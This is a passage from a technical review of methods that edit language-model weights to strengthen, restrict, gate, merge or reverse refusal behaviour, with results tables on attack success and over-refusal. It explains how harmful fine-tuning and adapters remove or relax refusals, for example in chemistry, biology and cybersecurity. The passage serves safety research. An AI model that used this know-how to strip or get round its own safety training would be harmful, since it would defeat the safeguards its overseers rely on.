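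For an input vector h, the formula adds α(w̄ᵀh)s to the output, where w̄ᵀh is the average entry of Wh. If that average is negative, the edit pushes the model away from refusal. Flipping the arbitrary signs of positions in the residual stream, as Sweeney did, also changes the average but not the model's behaviour, so two models that behave identically could receive different edits.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, use a rank-one update without this problem:

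W + λv(vᵀW)

The vector v is again a safety direction of length 1. The component of the output along v becomes 1 + λ times as large, and everything at right angles to v stays the same, so λ = 0.2 strengthens that component by 20 per cent. This rescales the output along a single direction. Like a multiplier on one row of a matrix, it can strengthen an existing response but can't create one, because a component of zero stays zero.

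Han and Takahashi computed the directions once from each family's safety-trained model, then applied them to eight other public versions of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B. With a separate direction for each layer and λ = 0.2, attack success fell by an average of 8.5 points in the Llama versions and 3.5 in the Qwen versions, while over-refusal rose by about 2 points in both. In the Llama versions, RESTA reduced attack success by only 5.9 points but also lowered over-refusal by 1.6. Over-refusal rose more in bigger models. At λ = 0.4, it rose by 4.4 points in versions of Llama-3.1-8B and 7.6 in versions of Qwen3.5-27B, while attack success fell by 1.3 and 5.6 points.

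Another experiment changed the direction but kept λ fixed. Han and Takahashi had computed the original directions using harmful prompts and harmless ones, with the harmless prompts taken from tests of over-refusal and general ability. For two models that had responded badly, they replaced the harmless prompts with ordinary instructions and kept the harmful prompts. In the next table, a negative number is an improvement.

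| Model | Harmless prompts used | Change in attack success | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vikhr (Llama) | Test prompts | −0.5 | +4.8 |
| Vikhr (Llama) | Ordinary instructions | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen) | Test prompts | −4.6 | +4.2 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen) | Ordinary instructions | −1.6 | −4.5 |

In both models, over-refusal increased with the old direction but decreased with the new one. No positive λ would be expected to produce that decrease with the old direction, at least while the effect stays roughly proportional to λ. However, the choice of direction didn't always matter so much. As a control, Han and Takahashi tried the plain average over all prompts, with no contrast between harmful and harmless ones. At the same λ of 0.2, it raised attack success by 2.4 points in the Llama versions but lowered it by 5.7 points in the Qwen versions, a larger drop than the proper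 safety direction produced.

Differences of a few points are uncertain. Han and Takahashi scored replies by a majority vote of three judge models, which agreed unanimously on only 22.4 per cent of them. For the smaller models, using a single judge instead of the majority could turn the average safety gain into a loss.

The refusal direction also varies within a model family. Han and Takahashi computed it separately for each version of Llama-3.2-1B and found that its cosine with the safety-trained model's direction ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. The cosine did not predict where the edit would work. One version with a low cosine gained 6.5 points on an average of four measures, including safety and over-refusal, while a Qwen version with a cosine near 1 gained 0.1.

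Even in a suitable direction, a change works only up to a certain size. Han and Takahashi began with λ = 1 and reduced it wherever a small set of trial prompts produced collapsed text. They cite research describing "safety basins", regions of weight space around an aligned model that even a small change can move it out of. A basin may extend further in one direction than in another, so the size of a change needs testing even when its direction is suitable.

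### Looking for a safety subspace

Several repair methods assume that safety occupies a subspace of the weights, a set of directions separate from those used for other skills. If so, an engineer could filter an update by direction, removing the parts that threaten safety and keeping the rest. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models.

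Their projection test works as follows:

1. Subtract a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, to get the alignment update.
2. In each weight matrix, find the k output directions that this update uses most. Together they form the candidate safety subspace.
3. Fine-tune the aligned model on mathematics, on harmful examples, or on a mixture of the two.
4. Split the new update into the part that writes within the subspace and the part that writes outside it, and test the model with only one of the parts.
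5. Repeat with subspaces of k random directions.

The share of an update's squared length inside the subspace rose steadily with k, at the same rate for harmful and mathematics training and for random subspaces. If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful updates should be more concentrated there than mathematics updates. The candidate directions affected behaviour more than random ones, but they strengthened mathematics as well as harmful answers.

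Training Qwen2.5-3B on the mixed data, four-fifths mathematics and one-fifth harmful, raised its mathematics accuracy from 61 to 73 per cent and its automatic harm score, on a scale of 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. With only the part of the weight update that lay along the top half of the alignment directions, the model scored 65 per cent and 1.69, compared with 64 per cent and 1.57 for a random half. The alignment half therefore kept a third of the mathematics gain and about two-fifths of the added harm, while the random half kept a quarter and a fifth. The alignment directions may matter slightly more for harm than for mathematics, but a filter that removed them would also remove much of the useful skill.

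Such a filter could still fail because the alignment update is a poor guide to where safety lies. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates directly. For two updates, they took the strongest output directions of each and calculated

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The columns of Q are the k₁ directions and the columns of R are the k₂ directions, with the directions in each set at right angles to one another. The overlap is 1 if one subspace contains the other, 0 if they are at right angles, and 0.5 if they are planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular. Two random subspaces have an average overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. With 400 directions in each set and 4,096 entries, that is about 0.10.

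All the updates overlapped more than chance would predict, and the strongest overlap was between the mathematics update and the harmful one. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should have overlapped most, since one adds refusals, the other removes them, and reversing an update leaves its subspace unchanged. An update from training only on safe replies also overlapped most with the mathematics update.

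This is good evidence against trying to preserve safety by protecting the largest directions of an alignment update, but weaker evidence that no useful filter exists. The training on safe replies started from base models, so it probably taught them how to answer questions as well as when to refuse. The tests also cover only output directions, although safety training can distinguish requests by their inputs, as Jain and colleagues found in their artificial language. The LSSF filter described earlier worked, perhaps because its directions came from the model's behaviour during refusals rather than from the largest changes in the weights.

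Arazzi and colleagues give different evidence against a shared direction. For each of their eight fields, they computed the correction that turns the unsafe adapter into its safe counterpart in Qwen2.5-7B, then compared the corrections matrix by matrix. The average cosine similarity between fields was 0.028, and none of the 5,488 comparisons exceeded 0.30 in absolute value. The correction that made a medical adapter safe, for example, was almost unrelated to the one that made a legal adapter safe. The researchers conclude that no single fixed direction can make every adapter safe.

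### The same effect from different weights

The cosines of Arazzi and colleagues are compatible with Arditi's evidence that refusal follows a single direction. The cosines concern weights, Arditi's evidence concerns internal vectors, and very different weight changes can move those vectors in the same direction.

The simplest updates show why. A rank-one update uaᵀ responds to inputs along a and writes the result along u. For two such updates,

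cos(uaᵀ, vbᵀ) = cos(u, v) · cos(a, b)

Suppose two rank-one weight updates, uaᵀ and vbᵀ, both write along the refusal direction, so cos(u, v) = 1, but one responds to features of medical requests and the other to features of legal requests. If those features are at right angles, cos(a, b) = 0, so the cosine between the updates is also 0. Each update still raises refusal in the same way on its own kind of request. Updates in different layers can also have the same effect later in the network, even though they change different weights.

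Measurements by Arazzi and colleagues fit this explanation. They computed the difference between a base model's average internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how far a repaired adapter moved the vectors along that direction. Near the end of the network, the shift was 36.7 for plain harmful prompts, 17.1 for harmful prompts with their words in reverse order, and 6.1 for harmless questions. The repair therefore moved the vectors in the expected direction, and mostly for the requests it should affect.

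The low cosines also don't rule out a correction that works in every field. An unsafe adapter and its safe counterpart had an average cosine of only 0.207, although both were trained on the same professional data. Much of each correction may therefore reflect chance differences between two training runs. Training the same safe adapter twice and comparing the results would show how much.

The corrections could still share a component despite these differences. If every correction consisted of the same common part plus an unrelated remainder, the cosine between two corrections would equal the common part's share of the squared length. With a cosine of 0.028, the common part would be about 17 per cent as long as the whole correction, since 0.17² is roughly 0.028. That might be large enough to matter, since flow matching made adapters much safer after covering about 2 per cent of the distance.

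The perceptron's solution was close to universal. The adapters it produced for different fields had an average cosine of 0.909 with one another, compared with 0.085 for adapters that had real safety training. They became safer by becoming nearly identical, but lost much of their expertise. Bhardwaj and colleagues also reduced attack success in five LoRA models with a single safety vector. So a fixed change can work across tasks, but researchers wouldn't find it by training a separate correction for each task.

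Ponkshe and colleagues question the other half of this explanation, because they found no distinct safety subspace in the internal vectors either. They used the same measure of overlap to compare vectors from 5,000 mathematics prompts with vectors from two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with mathematics. A single refusal direction could still exist even if the subspaces overlapped almost completely. Two groups of vectors can vary along the same thousand directions, and so have nearly identical subspaces, while their averages differ along one of those directions. That difference would still separate the groups. The team also recorded the vector for the last token of each reply, whereas ROSI typically uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has begun to answer.

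We can conclude at most that refusal has a direction in the internal vectors that is useful for editing several models, though it drifts with fine-tuning and isn't the only thing that matters. The corresponding weight changes vary much more. An engineer is therefore more likely to find a reusable setting by deriving a weight change from measured internal vectors than by averaging the weight changes from separate training rounds.

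### Shrinking an update by direction

Direction and size can also be combined. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, repair an unsafe LoRA by shrinking different parts of it by different amounts, depending on how well each part lines up with alignment training. Whereas IRR removes individual entries partly by their signs, CSULoRA works on whole directions. For each matrix, it follows these steps:

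1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get the alignment update V.
2. Find the main output directions and the main input directions of V, keeping enough to account for 95 per cent of its squared length.
3. Split the LoRA's update into four blocks. One uses main directions for both input and output, one only for output, one only for input, and one for neither.
4. Keep the first block unchanged, and multiply each of the others by a number γ between 0 and 1.
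5. Add the blocks together and find the closest matrix with the LoRA's original rank.

The multiplier for a block with squared length E is

γ = 1 / (1 + E/E_ref), with E_ref = E_both + 0.05·E_total

E_both is the squared length of the block that uses main directions on both sides. A block that is small compared with this one hardly changes, while a block that makes up most of the update shrinks a lot. Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the block with both, 16 for output only, 20 for input only and 60 for neither. Then E_ref is 4 + 5 = 9.

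| Main directions used | Squared length | Multiplier γ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 1 (unchanged) |
| Output only | 16 | 0.36 |
| Input only | 20 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 60 | 0.13 |

The 0.05 term stops the multiplier γ from falling below 1/21, or about 5 per cent, so CSULoRA never removes a block completely. Every multiplier is positive, but the update as a whole changes direction because its parts shrink unequally. The multipliers don't depend on the update's overall size, because doubling the LoRA's strength would quadruple all the squared lengths and leave every γ the same.

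Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. They compared CSULoRA with RESTA and with SafeLoRA, which projects selected layers fully onto the alignment subspace.

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B, instructions followed | Attack success | Gemma-3-4B, instructions followed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
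| Original chat model | 73.57% | 2.69% | 76.50% | 2.50% |
| Fine-tuned | 82.96% | 60.58% | 84.42% | 48.85% |
| SafeLoRA | 80.89% | 62.12% | 85.06% | 4.04% |
| RESTA | 66.47% | 5.19% | 63.57% | 6.54% |
| CSULoRA | 79.20% | 1.73% | 85.78% | 1.35% |

CSULoRA made both models slightly safer than the originals and kept most or all of the new skill, but the comparison doesn't show how much of this came from changing the update's direction rather than its size. In the invented example, the repaired update is only about 30 per cent as long as the original update. Multiplying the whole LoRA by 0.3 would shrink it just as much, and blending experiments suggest that this alone could restore many refusals with little loss of the new skill. The comparison doesn't include such a version. It also doesn't measure over-refusal, and the attack success rate is based on a search for refusal phrases, so a harmless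 or incoherent answer without one counts as a successful attack.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call the alignment subspace only a proxy that may be "noisy, incomplete, or entangled with non-safety-related learning directions". They cite an earlier version of Ponkshe and colleagues' work as a reason for doubt. When Arazzi and colleagues tried CSULoRA on adapters from their eight professional fields, it reduced average attack success only from 54.1 to 43.6 per cent and kept 68 per cent of the knowledge. These adapters had become less safe without being trained on any deliberately harmful examples. CSULoRA may work best when a small set of unsafe examples has caused the damage, but the two studies also differ in their models, test prompts and scoring methods.

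## Adapters as adjustable safety settings

A good direction for a weight change does not by itself make a safety setting that a company can sell, revise and withdraw. The security company with its two versions would need four things:

1. Selectivity. The setting changes the model's response to the intended requests and to no others.
2. Reversal. Turning the setting off restores the earlier model exactly.
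3. Combination. Several settings work together as they do separately.
4. Persistence. The setting still works after the model has had further training.

Researchers have designed adapters and restricted updates with most of these aims in mind, and have tested selectivity far more than persistence.

### Restricting where an update can act

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tried to make refusals selective by limiting an update to a circuit, a small part of the network that seems to produce the behaviour. For each category of harm, such as crime, their method, C-ΔΘ, works as follows:

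1. Run the model twice on each harmful prompt, adding the opening of a refusal in one run and the opening of an answer in the other.
2. Score every output channel of the MLP blocks by estimating how much the next-token probabilities would move if that channel took its value from the other run.
3. Keep the 15 or 20 per cent of channels with the highest scores. Their weights make up less than 5 per cent of the model.
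4. Compute a contrastive update, as in Fierro and Roger's weight steering, but let training change only those weights.
5. Add the update to the original model with a coefficient α.

Kasliwal and colleagues edited six Llama and Gemma models for five categories: crime, hate, sexual content, health advice and legal advice. They tested each edit on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. As one baseline, they trained ordinary LoRAs only to refuse. These refused 93 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts but also 18.6 to 99.2 per cent of the harmless ones, which isn't surprising, because the training data contained no harmless prompts. An engineer can adjust the strength of any LoRA by multiplying it by a coefficient, although the paper says this baseline has no adjustable strength. A smaller coefficient might have made the results much less extreme.

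The next table shows the results averaged over the five categories. The unrestricted version changes the same MLP matrices without selecting channels, and another control uses the lowest-scoring channels.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful refused | Harmless refused | Gemma-3-4B, harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| Unrestricted | 65.0% | 8.3% | 65.9% | 5.2% |
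| Lowest-scoring channels | 44.7% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 8.2% |
| C-ΔΘ | 65.0% | 5.6% | 69.0% | 5.6% |

In Llama, C-ΔΘ refused as many harmful prompts as the unrestricted update and about a third fewer harmless ones. In Gemma, even the lowest-scoring channels gave nearly the same refusal rate on harmful prompts, so the choice of channels mattered much less. It may also matter less in Llama than it appears to from the table, because both sets of channels used the same α and the lowest-scoring ones may have produced a weaker update that needed a larger coefficient.

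Kasliwal and colleagues attribute C-ΔΘ's advantage over the unrestricted update to the selection of channels alone. However, they trained C-ΔΘ directly for eight passes through the data and the unrestricted update with LoRA for 25. They also chose C-ΔΘ's coefficients with a cap on over-refusal, but set the unrestricted update's coefficients to match C-ΔΘ's refusals of harmful prompts.

Another of their experiments suggests that a well-chosen coefficient can have much of the same effect. They trained contrastive LoRAs on every weight matrix of Gemma-3-4B and varied α. The table gives averages over the five categories, followed by the over-refusal caused by the health update alone, with its log-odds.

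| α | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harmless refused, health update | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% | −5.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.8% | 2.8% | 4.2% | −3.1 |
| 1.5 | 91.6% | 23.2% | 40.2% | −0.4 |
| 2.0 | 98.3% | 60.8% | 89.2% | 2.1 |

At α = 1, this update to the whole network caused half as much over-refusal as C-ΔΘ, and its refusal rate on harmful prompts was only four percentage points lower. Kasliwal and colleagues made their main comparison at α = 1.5, by which point over-refusal had risen steeply in three categories. The log-odds in the last column rise by between 2.0 and 2.7 at each step, so the underlying change is close to the straight line of the simple refusal model. A percentage changes fastest in the middle of its range, even if the log-odds rise steadily. Kasliwal and colleagues call the steep rise a cliff and conclude that the unrestricted update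 can't be tuned smoothly, but an engineer could deal with the rise by trying smaller steps between 1 and 1.5.

Selectivity also means leaving other kinds of harmful request alone, which C-ΔΘ did not do. After the edit for legal advice, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on a separate benchmark rose from 67.5 to 97.5 per cent for sexual content, from 76.2 to 95 per cent for hate and from 88.3 to 98.9 per cent for crime. Overlap between the selected channels helps explain this spillover, as any two categories shared about 73 per cent of their channels on average, compared with 20 per cent under random selection. The spillover is welcome in a general safety upgrade but would be a nuisance to a company that wanted stricter answers only about computer security.

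### Setting the strength for each request

*CLEAR* keeps the update fixed but varies its strength from request to request. The model first reads the prompt with the safety LoRA switched off. A small network, the gate, converts internal vectors from three layers into a number q between 0 and 1. The model then uses the weights W + qΔW to process the prompt again and write its whole reply.

The LoRA learns only from harmful prompts paired with safe replies. The gate learns from about 260,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, with extra weight on those that are easy to confuse. One part of its training compares pairs of prompts and adds the penalty

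max(0, m − (q_unsafe − q_safe))

Suppose the required gap m is 0.7, and the gate scores an unsafe prompt 0.8 and a safe one 0.3. The gap is 0.5, which is 0.2 too small, so the penalty is 0.2. Training therefore pushes apart the scores of unsafe and safe prompts, which directly set how strongly the adapter acts.

For any single request, this is plain rescaling, because the gate multiplies a fixed update by one non-negative number. Across requests it can do something that no fixed coefficient can. The margin becomes

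m(x) = m₀(x) + q(x)g(x)

In the earlier example, a disguised attack had (m₀, g) values of (−1, 0.2) and a benign request had (−4, 1), so every fixed coefficient high enough to block the attack also blocked the benign request. If the adapter is six times as strong, and the gate gives the attack a score of 1 and the benign request a score of 0.1, the margins are 0.2 and −3.4, and the model refuses only the attack. But if the disguise also lowers the gate's score for the attack to 0.1, the attack's margin is −0.88 and the model answers it. The reordering depends entirely on how the gate has learned to score prompts, and the adapter's direction is also learned.

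The next table compares the gated adapter with an ordinary LoRA of the same size that is always on.

| Version | Llama-3-8B, attack success | Over-refusal | School mathematics | Gemma-2-2B, attack success | Over-refusal | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.25% | 2.8% | 75.06% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.47% |
| LoRA, always on | 0% | 6.4% | 66.72% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.21% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.46% | 0% | 9.6% | 41.62% |

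In Llama, the gate preserved most of the mathematical ability that the ordinary LoRA lost, and reduced over-refusal a little. In Gemma, it preserved less, and over-refusal was twice as high as with the LoRA always on. A gate can increase over-refusal, even though it can only weaken an adapter, because training adjusts the two together and the model uses only their product, qΔW. If the gate gives middling scores, the adapter can grow to compensate, and it then acts too strongly on any harmless prompt with a high score. A penalty on the adapter's size limits this growth but doesn't prevent it.

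Gemma's results also depended on how the gate was trained. With a gate trained only to classify prompts, without the extra weighting and the pairwise penalty, attack success rose from 0 to 3.25 per cent and over-refusal from 9.6 to 14.4 per cent. Changing a coefficient would usually reduce one of these errors and increase the other, so the rise in both suggests that the gate recognised harmful prompts less accurately.

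The gate recognised unsafe prompts better in larger models. In Qwen2.5 models, the chance that it scored a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one rose from 78 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters to 96 per cent at seven billion. The average scores of the two groups still differed by only 0.24 in the larger model and 0.09 in the smaller one. So a gate can rank prompts well without switching the adapter fully on for one group and off for the other. Running the same trained adapter at a fixed strength equal to the gate's average score would show how much the gate contributes in these models, but *CLEAR* does not include that comparison.

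The gate also sets q once, from the prompt. The experiments cover only single exchanges, so they don't test conversations that become harmful gradually.

### How few numbers an adapter needs

The always-on LoRA in the table changes only the query and value matrices of Llama-3-8B. It has about 3.4 million trained parameters, equal to 0.04 per cent of the model's size, and it stopped every attack in the test. Making a model refuse evidently takes few trained parameters, though making it refuse selectively may take more.

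A similar result holds for reasoning models, which safety training can make worse at working through hard problems. Xue and Mirzasoleiman reported in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) that training with LoRA made these models about as safe as training all their weights did, while largely preserving their reasoning.

Three other kinds of adapter are relevant to the difference between rescaling and structure. IA3 trains only multipliers, which start at 1. It learns one for each entry of the attention keys and values and one for the output of each hidden unit in the MLP blocks, for a total of 524,288 in Llama-3-8B. Multiplying an entry of a key is equivalent to multiplying a row of the key matrix, and multiplying a hidden unit's output is equivalent to multiplying a column of the down-projection. As long as the multipliers stay positive, IA3 is therefore the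 row and column rescaling described earlier, with the same limits.

VeRA also trains only multipliers, but it applies them to random matrices instead of the model's own weights:

W + diag(b) · B · diag(d) · A

Here B and A are random and stay frozen, and training sets only the two lists of multipliers, b and d. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 256 random directions, VeRA trains 4,352 numbers, compared with 32,768 for a rank-4 LoRA. The multipliers can be negative, and the update can write to the residual stream along directions that W never used. VeRA therefore builds a new update from random matrices rather than rescaling the model's existing weights, even though it learns only multipliers.

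DoRA separates size from direction. It adds a LoRA to the weight matrix, divides each column of the result by its length, and multiplies the column by a learned size m:

new column = m · (w + Δw) / ‖w + Δw‖

A column (3, 4), for example, has length 5. If the LoRA adds (1, −1) and m stays at 5, the new column is (4, 3), which has the same length but a different direction. If the LoRA adds nothing and m rises to 6, the new column is (3.6, 4.8), which is the original column rescaled. "Direction" here refers to the individual weight columns, not to the update as a whole.

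A researcher could use DoRA to compare the effects of rescaling and structural change on refusals by training only the sizes in one copy of a model and only the LoRA in another. No published study appears to have done this. Published safety adapters mostly use LoRA, and there is little evidence on whether IA3 or VeRA could learn to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Training IA3 for safety would be one way to test how row and column multipliers affect refusals.

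### Turning a setting off

A company that keeps the original weights can always turn a setting off exactly, by unloading the adapter or setting α to 0. If it has only the merged weights and the update, subtracting the update may not restore the originals, because models usually store weights in 16-bit formats, which round every result. In bfloat16, for example, adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 leaves it at 0.5, because the next number the format can hold is about 0.504. Subtracting 0.001 then gives about 0.498 instead of 0.5. Such errors are small, but a model with many of them is no longer the one the company tested. Merging a negated adapter has the same problem.

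Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, store a fine-tuned behaviour as a masked update:

W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW

Every entry of the mask M is 0 or 1. Setting them all to 0 gives the original model, and setting them all to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. The mask has an on–off switch for each row and each column of a matrix, and it applies an entry of the update only if the switches for that entry's row and column are both on. If half of the rows and half of the columns are on, a quarter of the update's entries remain.

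The team first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. They then train the switches and the update together to turn off as many switches as possible while keeping the model's error on the task within a fixed limit. Training them together turned off 2.4 to 2.9 times as large a share of the switches as training the switches alone, so the compact version depends on changing the update as well as selecting from it.

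Lin and colleagues tested this on four models with little or no safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Share of mask turned off | Original | Full update | Masked update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 32.0% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81% | 47.5% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 25.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 84% | 76.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

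Most of each update was unnecessary for refusing, and some of it hurt performance. In Mistral, the full safety update cut the score on the MMLU exam from 59.8 to 50.1 per cent, while the masked update left it at 57.0. The main results do not include over-refusal, so it isn't clear whether the masked models also became better at refusing only harmful requests.

The mask multiplies each entry of the update by 0 or 1, so it never reverses a sign, but it changes the update's direction by deleting parts of it. The update can be undone exactly because the original weights are stored separately, which would work equally well with an ordinary LoRA. The mask adds a record of where the safety behaviour sits, which could help a company audit it. Concentrating the behaviour also has a drawback, because specially optimised inputs moved the masked models closer to their unsafe originals than they moved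 ordinarily fine-tuned models.

### Combining settings

If a provider grants permissions separately for ten sensitive fields, its customers could have 1,024 combinations of permissions. Training a model for each combination would be impractical, but the provider could train ten adapters and add together the ones each customer needs. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for professionals whose credentials the provider has already checked. Each adapter relaxes refusals in one field. The adapters stay on the provider's servers, and users receive only the model's replies.

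Adding adapters works only if each one has almost no effect outside its own field. Tan and colleagues therefore train each adapter to leave the model's internal vectors unchanged on all other requests, focusing especially on those most likely to be affected by mistake. The next table gives refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B with one adapter at a time. The first three fields use expert-level questions, and the last column covers general harmful requests.

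| Authorised field | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

Each adapter had by far its largest effect in its intended field, but some effects on other fields were still large enough to matter. The chemistry adapter lowered refusals in biology by 18 points, probably because the two subjects overlap. The cybersecurity adapter, which the security company would want for its professional version, lowered refusals of general harmful requests by 14 points. The model would therefore refuse fewer of a verified security researcher's harmful requests even when they had nothing to do with security.

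Leaks like these can build up when a provider merges several adapters. For an internal vector h from a request outside all the authorised fields, the merged adapters change a matrix's output by ΔW₁h + ΔW₂h + …, and Tan and colleagues show that

‖ΔW₁h + ΔW₂h + …‖ ≤ ‖ΔW₁h‖ + ‖ΔW₂h‖ + …

Suppose each of five adapters moves the output by 2 per cent of its length. Together they can move it by at most 10 per cent. If the changes point in unrelated directions, the total is typically only about 4.5 per cent, because such changes combine approximately as in Pythagoras's theorem. However, these adapters all shift the internal vectors to reduce refusals, so their leftover effects could well point the same way and total nearly 10 per cent. The limit applies only to a single matrix with a fixed input. It doesn't guarantee anything about refusals, as Tan and colleagues point out, because a small change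 can alter the model's response to a request that was close to the refusal boundary.

In their tests, merging the adapters for hate speech and disinformation lowered refusal rates in those categories to 6.6 and 12.2 per cent respectively, and the team reports that other categories stayed close to the original model. They expect merging to be harder when adapters cover closely related fields or grant conflicting permissions. Gaps in the training data also cause problems. When they trained the hate speech adapter without disinformation requests among its examples of behaviour to preserve, refusals of disinformation fell as well.

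Kasliwal and colleagues measured the losses from merging updates that make a model stricter. In Gemma-3-4B, they merged their updates for sexual content and health advice.

| Version | Sexual content refused | Health advice refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Update for sexual content | 88.2% | – | 6.4% |
| Update for health advice | – | 53.0% | 6.0% |
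| Both merged | 82.2% | 39.6% | 1.6% |

The merged model refused fewer requests of every kind, as it would if merging had only weakened both updates. In log-odds, however, it kept about 89 per cent of the increase in refusals for sexual content and 83 per cent for health advice, compared with only about half for harmless requests, which suggests that merging also had another effect. The two updates may have similar effects on requests that should be refused but make different mistakes, so the mistakes partly cancel. The figures for harmless requests come from very few refusals, though (1.6 per cent of 500 prompts is eight). In Llama-3.2-3B, merging two or three categories changed the results by only about two points.

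These two cases are easier than the one the security company would face if it wanted to be stricter on one subject and looser on another. Two stricter updates can reinforce each other when merged, and the overlap between categories helps. But a stricter update that spills over into every category, as C-ΔΘ's did, would work against a looser adapter for cybersecurity. The company would have to measure the result for each pair of settings it planned to sell.

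### What further training does to a setting

Further training can cancel a setting's effect without undoing the change to the weights. Suppose a harmful request produces the internal vector h = (1, 1), and a safety update D responds to its first entry by adding a vector u to the output, which pushes the model towards refusal. A customer then fine-tunes the model. This adds another update, F, which responds to the second entry by adding −u. For this request the two cancel:

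(D + F)h = u − u = 0

The model answers the request as it did before the safety update, although every weight change in D is still there. The cosine between D and F is zero, so F doesn't point in the opposite direction to D. If u has length 1, the safety update moved the weights a distance of 1 from the original, and fine-tuning increased that distance to about 1.41. Comparing the weights with the original would therefore give no sign that the old behaviour had returned. For a request with h = (1, 0), the safety update would still work.

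Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments are consistent with this, since harmful fine-tuning removed standard refusals even though the frozen weights did not change. Training can evidently change behaviour a great deal without reversing the weight changes made by earlier training.

None of the main experiments with C-ΔΘ, the gated adapter, the masks or the merged permissions includes further training after the safety setting is in place. Such training could weaken the setting, because a mask or a restricted circuit protects only its own weights and the rest of the network can change to compensate. The gate may also fail because it relies on internal vectors from a frozen model. Training that model changes those vectors, so the gate may misclassify prompts even if the safety adapter still works.

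The company can avoid part of the problem by storing each setting separately from the model and reattaching it after every update. The repair experiments with safety vectors suggest that this often works but can fail badly, as when RESTA made a medical model less safe.

Retraining a setting that has stopped working can be quick. Tan and colleagues produced an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B in about four and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card, while CLEAR's gated adapter for a model of the same size took about five hours on a larger processor. The company would then have to repeat its tests of attack success and over-refusal for each group of customers and each combination of settings, which could easily take longer than the training if there are many combinations.
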